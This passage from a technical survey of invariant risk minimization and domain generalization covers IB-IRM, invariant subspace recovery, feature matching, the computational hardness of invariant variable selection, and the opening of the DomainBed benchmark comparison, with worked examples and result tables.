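In a two-bit example of fully informative features, the animal bit x_c is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, with equal probability, and the label equals x_c. The background bit x_e equals x_c with a probability that varies between environments but is always above one half. The background bit predicts the label, but it adds no information beyond x_c.

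In the original Colored MNIST, the digit is only partially informative, because the color depends on the final label, after the random flips. When the digit indicates label 1, that label is right 75% of the time. In the environment where color and label disagree in 10% of cases, the figure rises to 96% if the color also indicates 1 and falls to 25% if the color indicates 0.

In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, too, the log-odds of the label still depend on z_e once z_c is known, unless μ_e = 0.

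Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labeled by people have fully informative invariant features. They make an exception for blurred photographs, where the labeler may have to guess from the background.

When the invariant features are fully informative about the label, the best possible classifier is the same in every environment and ignores the background. Ordinary training may still not find it, because other classifiers can do equally well on the training data.

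### Overlap of support

The support of a feature is the set of values it can take, or, for a continuous feature, the region where its density is positive. The invariant features satisfy support overlap if every value they take in any test environment lies in the support of some training environment. The same definition applies to the environmental features. Overlap doesn't require equal frequencies. If both training countries have a few cows on sand, a test country where nearly all cows stand on sand still satisfies it. A test country with cows on snow would violate it, because neither training country has any.

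Joint overlap is stricter because it requires every combination of animal and background to appear in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM and IRM both succeed under joint overlap when the invariant features are fully informative, bounded and separated by a gap between the classes. The conference version of the paper states the theorem with only separate overlap of the two kinds of feature, which is too weak. If every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand, all the animals and backgrounds appear, but a classifier that uses only the background makes no training errors.

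Gaussian features can take any value, so the Gaussian model always satisfies joint overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues' non-linear failure still occurs, on backgrounds that are possible in training but almost never appear. Overlap that only requires feature values to be possible, however rare, therefore does little to protect a flexible network.

### When no algorithm can guarantee success

For linear classification, Ahuja and colleagues assume that the label is

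y = 1 if w*·z_c ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise, then flipped with probability q < ½

The input is an invertible linear function of z_c and z_e. The rule w* and the probability q of flipping the label are the same in every environment, but the distributions of z_c and z_e may change in any way. The flips are independent of all the features, so z_c is fully informative. The rule w* has an error of q in every environment, and no classifier can do better.

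Their Theorem 2 states that if the training values of z_c are bounded and leave a gap around the boundary, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of q in every environment.

Suppose two measurements of an animal's shape, a and b, both lie between 1 and 2 for every training cow and between −2 and −1 for every training camel. The rules "cow if a + b ≥ 0" and "cow if a + 2b ≥ 0" agree on every training animal but disagree about an animal with a = 3 and b = −2, which is a cow under the first rule and a camel under the second. Either rule would produce the same training data, so an algorithm returns the same classifier in both cases and is wrong about this animal in at least one. When it is wrong, its error is 1 − q in a test environment containing only such animals.

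The general proof tilts the true rule w* slightly. Let c be the smallest value of |w*·z_c| in training and B the greatest length of z_c. Adding a vector γ shorter than c/B to w* changes every training score by less than c, so no training label changes. There are infinitely many such tilted rules, and each disagrees with w* somewhere outside the training data. More environments don't help if they leave c unchanged. The argument also works for partially informative features, because it uses only c and B.

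The gap and the new animals together make extrapolation impossible. Without the gap, training animals would fill the space right up to the boundary, so any tilted rule would mislabel some of them. The data would then determine w* everywhere, including far outside the training region.

### When the animals are familiar but the backgrounds are new

Now suppose the invariant features do overlap. A classifier can still put a small weight on the background:

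score = w*·z_c + γ·z_e

If the training backgrounds are bounded and γ is short enough, the second term is always smaller than the gap, and every training example stays on the correct side. The classifier's error in each training environment is then q, the lowest possible, so no retrained classifier could improve on it and the IRM constraint holds. This classifier is therefore a solution to both ERM and IRM, however many environments there are. But in a test environment, z_e can shift far enough to reverse the prediction.

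In the two-bit example, the rule "cow if x_c + 0.9x_e ≥ 0.95" labels all four combinations of animal and background correctly, so reversing the correlation between them causes no errors. But if a new country has a background with the value −1, the rule gives a cow there a score of 0.1 and labels it a camel.

This failure is milder than the one Rosenfeld and colleagues found. In the Gaussian model with too few environments, a predictor that uses the background scores strictly better on IRM's objective than the ideal classifier. Here the ideal classifier is one of IRM's solutions, but so are many bad classifiers. Ahuja and colleagues count this as failure because the objective doesn't favor the ideal one over them.

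### Why limiting entropy removes the background

Their remedy comes from the information bottleneck, an older principle for learning a representation that keeps what predicts the label and discards as much else as possible. They measure what is kept by entropy, which is higher the more unpredictable a quantity is. Information-bottleneck IRM (IB-IRM) solves

minimize over w and Φ: the average entropy of w·Φ(x) across training environments

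subject to: average risk at most a threshold r, and the IRM constraint

Dropping the IRM constraint gives IB-ERM.

In the two-bit example, suppose the background matches the animal 90% of the time. A representation with both bits has an entropy of 1.47 bits, and one with only the animal has an entropy of 1 bit. Both allow perfect classification, so the bottleneck selects the animal alone, which has the lower entropy. The background alone also has an entropy of 1 bit, but it causes errors.

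The proof for the linear model assumes that in training z_e = A z_c + W, where W is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of z_c. A score that uses the background can then be rewritten as

u·z_c + v·z_e = (u + Aᵀv)·z_c + v·W

The last term is independent noise. The score has the correct sign for every value of W, including those where the noise pushes it toward the wrong label, so removing the noise leaves every sign correct. Removing it also lowers the entropy, because the sum of two independent, bounded, non-constant quantities has higher entropy than either one. Any solution that uses the background can therefore be improved, so an optimal solution must have v = 0.

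This proof has a gap for continuous features. Shrinking a continuous score lowers its entropy without changing its sign, so Ahuja and colleagues require the weights to have some minimum length. The improved score may violate that requirement. Suppose |z_c| lies between 1 and 2, z_e equals z_c plus noise of at most 0.1, and the weights must have length at least 1. The score 0.8z_c − 0.6z_e then differs from 0.2z_c by at most 0.06. It classifies all the training data correctly and has much lower entropy than z_c, although it uses the background. Requiring a minimum size for the scores instead of the weights would repair the proof. Discrete features don't have this problem, since rescaling them leaves their entropy unchanged.

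Limiting entropy alone is not enough when the invariant features are partially informative. In one of the paper's examples, the label depends on two invariant bits together, while a single environmental bit predicts it more accurately in training. The bottleneck then favors the environmental bit, and only the invariance constraint rules it out.

Some problems need both the IRM constraint and the bottleneck. Suppose someone adds a border to each Colored MNIST image that usually matches the digit, not the final label. The IRM constraint excludes the color, because its relation to the label changes. The border gives no information about the label beyond what the digit gives, so the IRM constraint allows it and the bottleneck is needed to remove it.

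### Which method works where

Ahuja and colleagues combine these results with earlier ones in a table. "Yes" under a method means it has a guarantee for all test environments.

| Task | Invariant features | Overlap of invariant features | Overlap of environmental features | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Full or partial | No | Either | No | No | No | No |
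| Classification | Full | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partial | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Classification | Full | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Partial | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regression | Full | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partial | Not needed | Not needed | No | Yes | No | Yes |

IRM has an advantage over ERM only when the invariant features are partially informative about the label. In classification, the environmental features must also overlap. When classification involves new backgrounds, both methods need the bottleneck.

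Several entries depend on conditions that the table leaves out. The impossibility result in the top row requires the gap between classes. IRM's success in the fifth row relies on Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem, which requires more environments than environmental features. Its success in partially informative regression requires more than 2d environments, where d is the dimension of the input. The guarantee for IB-IRM in the third row covers only binary features and representations that select some of those features without changing them.

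### Why regression needs less

Regression avoids the problem of new backgrounds because squared error depends on the size of a prediction as well as its sign. Suppose the target equals z_c exactly, and z_e is z_c plus noise. A predictor with weight b on z_e and 1 − b on z_c outputs z_c plus b times the noise. Its squared error is b² times the noise variance, so ERM sets b to zero. In classification, the same output has the right sign for every training example as long as the noise term is smaller than the gap, so any small b is acceptable.

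Two linear functions that agree throughout a small region agree everywhere, so the training data don't have to cover the test data. When the invariant features are only partially informative, ERM uses the background because the background helps predict the noise in the target. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for IRM then applies. Its condition on the environments concerns only averages of squares and products of the features. Ahuja and colleagues show that bounded features can produce any such averages, so the theorem holds even if the test features lie far outside the training range.

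As in regression, the data determine the size of each weight in the Gaussian classification model, as well as the sign of the score, when the model is fitted with the logistic loss. This is because its log-odds are a linear function of the features, and the labels become gradually less certain towards the boundary.

### From entropy to a variance penalty

Entropy is hard to optimize directly, so Ahuja and colleagues penalize variance instead. For a given variance, no continuous distribution has a higher entropy than the Gaussian, so a low variance guarantees a low entropy. Their practical objective is

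minimize over Φ: Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ·‖∇_{w | w=1.0} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² + γ·Var(Φ)]

The middle term is the IRMv1 penalty, so the method inherits that penalty's weaknesses, as the paper acknowledges.

The variance term also speeds up training. In the two-bit example, with values of ±1 and an exponential loss, gradient descent on the ERM objective eventually finds the classifier that ignores the background, but very slowly. Suppose the background matches the animal 90% of the time and γ is 0.58. With the penalty, the weight on the background falls to a thousandth of the weight on the animal after about 18 units of training time. Without it, the ratio is still about 0.4 at that point and about 0.15 after 2,600 units. (The theorem in the paper gives looser bounds on the same quantities.)

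### Experiments

Ahuja and colleagues tested the four methods on synthetic data with linear models. In the cow and camel problem, the invariant features are fully informative about the label, and the background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the first three environments. The other problem uses the Gaussian model. The table gives the test error in percent, averaged over 50 datasets. The last column shows the error of a model trained on data without the misleading correlation.

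| Problem | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | No misleading correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | 3 | 42 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cows and camels | 6 | 37 | 46 | 2 | 43 | 0 |
| Gaussian model | 3 | 48 | 48 | 49 | 48 | 1 |
| Gaussian model | 6 | 33 | 14 | 26 | 19 | 1 |

IB-ERM almost solved the cow and camel problem, as the theory predicts. IB-IRM should have solved it too, but failed with six environments. The theory describes exact solutions, while the experiment used weighted penalties. The weights were chosen with data from the training environments, on which good and bad classifiers can look alike. In the Gaussian model, IRM helped only with the larger number of environments, and its results varied widely between datasets. In a regression problem with partially informative features and three environments, the mean squared error was 13.4 for ERM, 13.0 for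 IB-ERM, 11.2 for IRM and 11.7 for IB-IRM, compared with 10.4 without the misleading correlation.

The results on images, in percent correct, were:

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 67.7 |
| Colored MNIST, covariate shift | 60.3 | 61.5 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 54.1 |
| COCO with colored backgrounds | 22.7 | 18.5 | 31.7 | 25.1 |

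The figures for the original Colored MNIST come from models whose penalty weights were chosen with data from the test environment. With weights chosen on the training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. IB-ERM's 50.2% is no better than guessing between the two classes.

In the covariate-shift version, which here has ten classes, the label is the true digit, so the invariant features are fully informative. IB-ERM scored more than 11 points higher than ERM but still far below the 99.0% of a model trained without the misleading correlation. New backgrounds can't explain ERM's failure on this dataset, because one training environment colors a tenth of its images at random, so every combination of digit and color in the test also occurs in training. With unlimited data, an exact ERM solution should succeed. Slow training and limited data are likelier causes. In Ahuja's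 paper on sample sizes, ERM's error on a two-class version fell sharply as the training set grew.

COCO matches the theory of new backgrounds more closely. Its test images show objects on background colors that never appear in training, and IB-ERM scored nine points higher than ERM. Both this result and the one on Terra Incognita depend on the assumption that the labelers ignored the background.

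IB-IRM did not clearly beat the better of the two single penalties in any of these tests. A user of IB-IRM doesn't need to know whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative, but the failure with six environments makes even that advantage uncertain in practice.

### When only part of the relation is stable

All of these guarantees assume that the relation between the invariant features and the label never changes. If it does, requiring full invariance can discard useful features. For example, suppose

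Y = X₁ + c·X₂ + noise

where c is 1 in half of the environments and −1 in the rest, and X₁, X₂ and the noise are independent with variance 1. IRM can't keep X₂, because its best weight differs between environments. Using X₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 2, while a predictor that knew c would have an error of 1.

*Balancing Fairness and Robustness via Partial Invariance* (2021) proposes dividing the environments into groups and applying IRM within each. In the example, IRM could then keep X₂ in both groups and still drop an effect of Y whose strength varies within each group. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) develops the idea for cases where no invariant representation captures everything useful about the label.

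The approach leaves fewer environments in each group, which in the linear analysis makes it easier for an environmental feature to pass the constraint. It also requires knowing which group a new environment belongs to. *Balancing Fairness and Robustness via Partial Invariance* notes that finding the right groups is hard without prior information about how the data arose.

A more recent method adapts to each new environment by using its unlabeled data. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, look for a set S of features for which

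P(Y = y | X_S = x) = ρ_y(x, ψᵉ(x))

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so it can be estimated from labeled training data. The function ψᵉ changes between environments but doesn't involve the label, so it can be estimated from the unlabeled test inputs.

Suppose the risk of a disease at a given age differs between hospitals, but the disease affects a blood measurement in the same way everywhere. Among 60-year-olds, the measurement averages 3 with the disease and 1 without it. If 60-year-olds at a new hospital average 1.5, a quarter of them must have the disease. In general, for two classes,

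P(Y = 1 | x) = (mᵉ(x) − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x))

where mᵉ(x) is the average measurement at age x in the new environment, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the averages with and without the disease. This works even if the relation between age and disease has changed completely. IRM would have to reject age as a feature, because that relation is unstable.

With L classes, the method solves a system of L equations, so it needs L − 1 direct effects of the label whose mechanisms never change. The set S must contain the other causes of those effects and no effects of the label. Hidden causes of the label are a problem only if they also directly influence the chosen effects. If only one stable effect is available, Goddard and Xiang assume a logistic form for the probabilities instead.

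The algorithm tries every possible choice of S and of the stable effects, or a sample of these choices when there are many features. It selects for low estimated test error and penalizes effects whose average prediction error differs between training environments. The test error is estimated from the classifier's own probabilities, so a wrong choice that produces overconfident probabilities can get a low estimate, and the penalty is the only safeguard against this.

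In simulations with two classes and one stable effect, the mechanism that produced the label changed sharply between training and test. The method was right about 95% of the time, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network and 50% for stabilized regression, which looks for sets of features with a stable relation to the target. It also beat the other methods at classifying the brightness of a green light into three levels, using data from a tabletop optical device called a light tunnel. None of the competing methods used the unlabeled test data, so the comparisons don't show how much of the advantage came from partial invariance and how much from the extra data.

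The classifier also leaves out useful evidence, because it uses the blood measurements only to estimate averages. At the new hospital, it would label every 60-year-old healthy, including one with a measurement of 3. Since the effect of the disease on the measurement is stable, Bayes' rule could combine the estimated risk with each patient's own result. In the light tunnel, the experimenters drew the brightness at random, so a set S that meets the conditions carries no information about the brightness. With such a set, the method can at best predict the level it estimates to be most common in the test environment.

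## Methods that need fewer environments

In the linear Gaussian model, IRM can keep using the background unless there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer environments, the data can't identify the background if its variance σ_e² is the same in every environment. If the variance differs between environments, the data can identify the background, but the IRM objective doesn't use this information.

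If the variance is the same in every environment, and there are at most d_e training environments with linearly independent means, then some background feature p·z_e has the same mean and variance for cows in every training country. It therefore looks as stable as the animal's shape. A second model, in which p·z_e is stable and a feature of the animal changes in countries not yet seen, would produce the same training data, so no method can use that data to tell the two models apart.

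If the variance differs between countries, the background feature that satisfies the IRM constraint has mean σ_e²m and variance σ_e², so both differ too. The feature satisfies the constraint because its best weight is 2m in every country. A method that also compared the variance across countries could reject it.

### Subtracting covariances

Wang and colleagues do this with invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR). It first finds combinations of pixels that contain no background, then trains an ordinary classifier on them. Since f is linear, a photograph can be written as

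x = S z_c + T z_e

where S and T are unknown matrices that are the same in every environment. The two kinds of feature are independent given the label, so the photographs of cows in environment e have the covariance matrix

Σ_e = σ_c² SSᵀ + σ_e² TTᵀ

Subtracting the matrices of two environments cancels the first term:

Σ_1 − Σ_2 = (σ_1² − σ_2²) TTᵀ

If this matrix sends a direction v to zero, then Tᵀv = 0, and v·x depends only on z_c. When x has d_c + d_e dimensions, there are d_c independent such directions, and together they preserve all the invariant features. ERM on the d_c projections v·x gives the optimal invariant predictor, so two environments are enough, however large d_e is.

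For example, suppose the two measurements x₁ = z_c + z_e and x₂ = z_c − z_e both mix the animal with the background. Let σ_c² be 1 in both countries, and let σ_e² be 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Among cows, each measurement has variance 2 in the first country and 5 in the second, and their covariance is 0 in the first and −3 in the second. Subtracting the second covariance matrix from the first gives a matrix with −3 on the diagonal and 3 elsewhere, which sends (1, 1) to zero. The corresponding combination, x₁ + x₂, equals 2z_c.

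This version, ISR-Cov, fails if the variances are equal, because their difference is then zero, and is unreliable if they are close. With 10,000 cows from each country and variances near 1, sampling error alone makes two variance estimates differ by about 0.02. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the calculation for many pairs of environments and averaging the resulting subspaces.

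The method also requires the spread of every background feature to change between environments and the spread of every invariant feature to stay the same. The Gaussian model guarantees the second condition, and the first whenever the variances differ, but real data may violate either. The subtraction would not remove a fence whose appearance varied equally in both countries. It would remove size if the animals in one country varied more in size, even if the relation between size and the label were stable enough for IRM to accept it.

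### Subtracting averages

The other version, ISR-Mean, uses the average photograph of a cow in each environment, which is Sμ_c + Tμ_e. The difference between two averages is

T(μ_i − μ_j)

so it contains only background. ISR-Mean collects these differences and keeps the directions perpendicular to all of them. It needs d_e + 1 environments in general position, because E environments give only E − 1 independent differences.

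When the variances are equal, ISR-Mean needs as many environments as IRM, and the argument at the start of this section shows that no improvement is possible. When the variances are unequal, ISR-Mean still needs only d_e + 1 environments, while a general guarantee for IRM needs one more. In the earlier example with two countries and one background feature, IRM selected the blend 3z_c + z_e. The average cows in those countries differ only in the background, so ISR-Mean removes the background feature.

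With too few environments, some of the background remains. In the example where the two countries have means (3, 1) and (1, 3), the means differ by (2, −2), so ISR-Mean can remove z_e1 − z_e2 but not z_e1 + z_e2. A classifier trained on everything that remains is the one IRM selects, and its accuracy in the reversed environment is 1.0%. If the background variance were 1 in one country and 4 in the other, ISR-Cov would remove both background features.

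The count is high partly because camels have the opposite means to cows, so their averages add no new directions. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) drop this symmetry and show that with k classes, about d_e/k + 1 environments are enough. With 1,000 background features and 100 kinds of animal, that is 11 environments. Their regression version needs d_e + 1 environments, but it assumes that the target is an exact linear function of the invariant features, and ordinary least squares would find the same predictor under the same conditions.

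Both versions need only an eigenvalue calculation and a convex fit, so they avoid the unstable training that affects IRM. In simulations with five invariant and five environmental features, ISR-Mean matched the optimal invariant predictor once there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov matched it with only two environments, but only after Wang and colleagues changed one of the benchmarks, which originally had equal variances.

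For photographs, ISR is applied to the last layer of a trained network. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean raised an ERM network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 76.1%, and ISR-Cov raised it to 82.5%. The environments were the two types of background, so the environment labels identified the misleading property. GroupDRO, which trains the network to minimize the loss of the worst group, reached 90.8% without ISR and between 90.4% and 91.0% with it.

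### Matching features in rounds

Chen and colleagues found nearly the same two-environment algorithm but called it "extremely brittle" because it depends closely on the data model. Their main proposal, iterative feature matching, needs more environments, but it relies on matching feature distributions, which people already do with neural networks.

Their guarantee assumes a linear map from features to input, a known number of invariant features and unlimited samples. The covariance matrix of the background in environment e is

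any fixed matrix + G_e G_eᵀ

where the entries of G_e are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The fixed part can be as unfavorable as an adversary likes. The random part makes it very unlikely that many background directions have the same spread in several environments by coincidence.

The algorithm divides the environments into small groups. In the first round, it finds the largest set of perpendicular directions whose covariances within each class match across the environments in the first group, and discards the rest. It repeats this on the remaining directions with the next group, until the number of directions left equals the number of invariant features.

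This works quickly because, by a rough count, each round removes at least half of the background directions. If k background directions survive a round, their k(k+1)/2 variances and covariances must agree across the group's three environments, which gives k(k+1) equations. Choosing k directions out of d_e gives k(d_e − k) free numbers, which is enough only if k is less than half of d_e. By this count, 1,000 background features take nine rounds and 27 environments.

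The argument depends on matching the environments in rounds. If the algorithm matched them all at once, a single background direction would have d_e − 1 free parameters and only E − 1 equations to satisfy, so one could remain until E exceeded d_e. With rounds, the algorithm must fix a subspace before it uses the next group of environments, and that subspace is unlikely to also match the new group.

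Chen and colleagues state that the number of environments needed is of order log d_e, but strictly speaking that is the number of rounds. Their main lemma also requires the number of environments in each round to grow with log d_e, so the total it guarantees is closer to (log d_e)². For large d_e, this is still far fewer than IRM needs in the same model.

In simulations with three invariant and 32 environmental features, iterative feature matching was more accurate than the other methods for the same number of environments. A second experiment added a row of 28 noise pixels to MNIST digits. The average noise depended on the digit in training but was unrelated to it in the test, and its covariance varied between 12 environments. Here the full algorithm would not have found features that predict the label, so the researchers tested only the idea of matching at several layers. They used CORAL,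 an older method that penalizes differences in the means and covariances of features. The results for a three-layer network were:

| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ERM | 56.0 |
| IRM | 56.1 |
| CORAL, last layer only | 65.2 |
| CORAL, every layer, separate environments for each | 75.5 |
| CORAL, every layer, all environments | 77.9 |

Matching at every layer helped a lot, but giving each layer its own environments did not, even though the proof depends on doing so. The researchers chose the penalty weights by test accuracy, so the reported results are optimistic.

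### When invariance extends to unseen environments

The guarantees above assume that unseen environments follow the same model as the training ones. More generally, Kamath and colleagues describe a family of environments by a parameter θ, which may consist of several numbers, and ask when a predictor that is invariant in the training environments is also invariant in the whole family.

It isn't enough for the probabilities to change continuously with θ. Their counterexample (Proposition 7) uses the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where α is the error rate of the digit and β that of the color:

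(α, β) = (0.1, 6θ/5) for θ up to ¼

(α, β) = ((6θ − 1)/5, 0.3) for θ above ¼

Suppose the training data include all of the infinitely many environments with θ below ¼. The digit is wrong 10% of the time in each of them, so the predictor 0.8X₁ is invariant across them. Above ¼, the color's error rate stays fixed while the digit's rises towards 100%, and the predictor's loss rises from 0.18 towards 1.62.

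Proposition 8 requires the probabilities to be analytic in θ, which rules out such sudden changes of direction. An analytic function equals its Taylor series around every point, so its behavior on a small interval determines it everywhere. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and θ ranges over a connected open set, almost any two training environments are enough to identify all the invariances of the family.

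To see why, take any group S of inputs. Its average label is n_S(θ)/d_S(θ), where d_S is the probability of the group and n_S is the average label multiplied by that probability. Suppose this ratio varies across the family. Two environments θ₁ and θ₂ conceal the variation only if one of them gives the group zero probability or

n_S(θ₁)·d_S(θ₂) − n_S(θ₂)·d_S(θ₁) = 0

The left side is an analytic function that is not identically zero, so its zeros have measure zero. A pair drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore conceals the variation with probability zero. Since there are finitely many groups, the probability that it does so for any of them is also zero.

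This argument covers full IRM, where a representation can only group the inputs. Scalar IRM, which the usual penalty approximates, has a continuum of candidate predictors, and their exceptional pairs could together include every pair. For scalar IRM, the proposition therefore requires the training values of θ to have positive measure, as an interval does. With infinitely many possible inputs, Kamath and colleagues need this stronger condition for full IRM too, and they leave open whether finitely many environments could be enough.

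The linear Gaussian model shows that two environments are not enough in general. When the variances are fixed, its distributions are analytic in μ_e, but with d_e or fewer environments there is still a background feature that is invariant across the training environments and nowhere else. Two environments are so informative in the finite case because there are only finitely many candidates to reject.

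Analyticity is also an assumption about unobserved environments. In the counterexample, data from below ¼ don't show the change. Even when all the invariances extend, IRM may select the wrong invariant predictor, as it did in Kamath and colleagues' earlier examples, which are analytic.

### Which sets of variables are invariant

If the candidate causes are measured directly, the candidates are subsets of variables, and there are again finitely many. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes exactly which subsets pass. The paper calls a set S invariant if the distribution of the label Y given the variables in S is the same in every environment. Its main theorem has three conditions:

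- No environment changes the mechanism that produces Y from its direct causes.
- If a set contains a descendant of Y, meaning a direct or indirect effect, the distribution of Y given that set differs between some environments.
- The same happens if a set omits a direct cause of Y.

A set of variables is then invariant exactly when it contains every direct cause of Y and no descendant of Y. The direct causes alone form the smallest invariant set, but usually not the only one. Y is independent, given its direct causes, of any variable that is neither a cause nor a descendant, so adding such variables keeps the set invariant.

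Much of the theorem follows directly from its conditions, since the last two exclude the other sets. Patel acknowledges that they are not derived from weaker assumptions. They are useful because they separate two requirements that people often combine as "sufficient diversity". The theorem also shows when it is safe to choose the invariant set with the lowest loss, as IRM does among representations. All the invariant sets predict equally well here, because the extra variables add no information.

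An example by Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, shows what happens when the third condition fails:

Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent causes of Y with the same distributions in two environments, and X₃ is an effect of Y whose strength differs between them. The sets {X₁, X₂}, {X₁}, {X₂} and the empty set are then all invariant. The smallest invariant set is empty, and invariant causal prediction also returns the empty set because it takes the intersection of all invariant sets. Choosing the invariant set with the lowest loss correctly gives {X₁, X₂}. For {X₁, X₂} to be the smallest invariant set, the distributions of X₁ and X₂ would also have to differ between the environments.

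With limited data, a method must also distinguish small changes from noise. Patel measured how often tests wrongly rejected the true causes, with a target rate of 5%. Two natural designs did so 49% and 100% of the time on linear data, while the design Patel chose did so 6% to 9% of the time across three kinds of data. Large differences between environments make invariance informative but leave few comparable examples for testing it.

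In a simulation with 1,000 variables, four of which were causes, the method that intersects all accepted sets found 41% of the causes at the largest sample size, with no false positives. A linear version of IRMv1 found none. These averages come from only eight simulated datasets, and IRMv1 was not designed to select variables.

### The cost of searching

Even with two environments and unlimited data, finding an invariant set of variables can take too long. Thirty variables have about a billion subsets to check. Gu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time in the worst case unless P = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

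Their problem is to decide, given the exact covariances of the variables with one another and with Y in two environments, whether any set of variables has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both. They prove this NP-hard by a reduction from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions. For any such list, they construct two environments in which such a set of variables exists exactly when all the conditions can be satisfied together.

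The reduction preserves the number of solutions, which matters because a problem might be hard only when it has many conflicting answers. Using a randomized reduction, Gu and colleagues show that the problem remains hard even when the right set can be identified from the data, meaning that every set with a misleading variable has different coefficients in the two environments. It also remains hard when all these differences are large. The result rests on a more standard assumption than the sparse-recovery barrier found by Zhou, Li and colleagues, but it concerns the worst case, so typical datasets may not be hard.

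ISR-Cov runs quickly because the Gaussian model has much more structure. Given the label, the invariant and environmental features are uncorrelated, and the spread of every environmental feature changes between environments. One subtraction then separates the two kinds of features without any search. According to Gu and colleagues, the problem remains hard even if the covariances among the true causes stay fixed.

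They also propose a compromise, which minimizes

average squared error + γ Σⱼ w_k(j)·|βⱼ|

Here βⱼ is the coefficient of variable j, and w_k(j) measures how much predictions can vary between environments when the model includes that variable. The number k limits the size of the sets of variables examined when computing these weights. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary least squares. A large γ gives the causal coefficients, and a small k is enough for this if the relations among the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. Otherwise k may have to be as large as the number of variables, which makes the amount of computation exponential again. Intermediate values of γ keep some of the background's predictive power, which is useful if the correlation is likely to weaken but not reverse.

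### When ERM is already optimal

The Gaussian results require success in every environment the model allows, however extreme. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, by Dwork (2025), instead studies how many training environments, drawn at random from a family, are needed for reasonably low error on every member of that family. The number depends on what the paper calls the domain shattering dimension, a property of the family and the candidate predictors.

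Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, adds that the number of samples needed per environment falls in inverse proportion to the number of environments, down to a fixed minimum. However, the proof wrongly assumes that one predictor trained on all the environments has an average training loss no higher than that of separate predictors trained on each, when its loss is actually at least as high. For example, if two environments give opposite labels to the same inputs, any one predictor is wrong half the time on average, whatever the sample size.

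In each round of the game in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021), the learner chooses a predictor, and an opponent then chooses a test environment by mixing E fixed environments in any proportions. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the single predictor that would have done best over the whole sequence.

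Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that for strongly convex losses, which have one minimum and curve upwards everywhere, the opponent can force a regret of order log t after t rounds unless one predictor is best in all E environments. ERM on all the environments seen so far has a regret of the same order, so even a method that knows the E environments in advance can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

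This is compatible with ERM's failures elsewhere because the goal is different. If grass helps prediction in most rounds, the best fixed predictor uses it too. If the sequence is so hostile that the invariant predictor is best, ERM's average loss approaches that predictor's, but only after ERM has incurred losses in hostile environments and learned from them, whereas IRM is supposed to succeed in the first hostile environment.

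The opponent becomes much stronger if the mixing weights can be negative, as in risk extrapolation, even if how negative they can be is limited. Subtracting one convex loss from another can give a non-convex loss. For example, 2β² − (β⁴ + β²/2) equals 1.5β² − β⁴, which falls without limit as β grows. If the opponent can respond to each choice, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret shrinks to zero.

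If the opponent must fix the whole sequence in advance, the average regret can shrink to zero, but achieving this is NP-hard. The total regret after T rounds is at least of order √T. A version of ERM with added random noise reaches this rate, given a procedure that solves the non-convex minimization.

The reversed environment in Colored MNIST is an extreme case of this extrapolation. Raising the color's error rate from 10% and 20% in the training environments to 90% requires weights of −7 and 8. In the Gaussian model, no weights turn the training environments into a new reversed one, so ERM's optimality in this game does not extend to the reversed environments of the linear analysis.

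## Tests on benchmark data and neural networks

The theorems describe the exact minimum of IRM's objective on data from a known model. In benchmark studies, researchers train networks on images or text with an approximate penalty and measure accuracy in a held-out environment. IRM has mostly done no better than ERM in these studies. This result is consistent with the theory, since the datasets have few environments, but it doesn't confirm the theory, because most of the datasets lack the reversed correlations that would distinguish an invariant predictor from an ordinary one.

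### The DomainBed comparison

IRM belongs to the field of domain generalization, whose methods train models on several environments so that they do well in a new one. In 2020, papers in the field used different datasets, networks and tuning procedures, so their results were hard to compare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common testbed called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also co-written the IRM paper.

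The first release compared ERM, IRM and seven other algorithms on seven image datasets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST are synthetic. The other five (PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) consist of photographs or drawings from several sources. The researchers held out one environment at a time and trained on the rest. PACS, VLCS and Office-Home have four environments each, so IRM had three to learn from. For every algorithm and test environment, the researchers tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, including the penalty weight λ. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

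They used three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- Training validation picks the setting with the highest accuracy on unused examples from the training environments.
- Leave-one-out holds out each training environment in turn, trains on the others, and picks the setting with the highest average accuracy on the environments held out.
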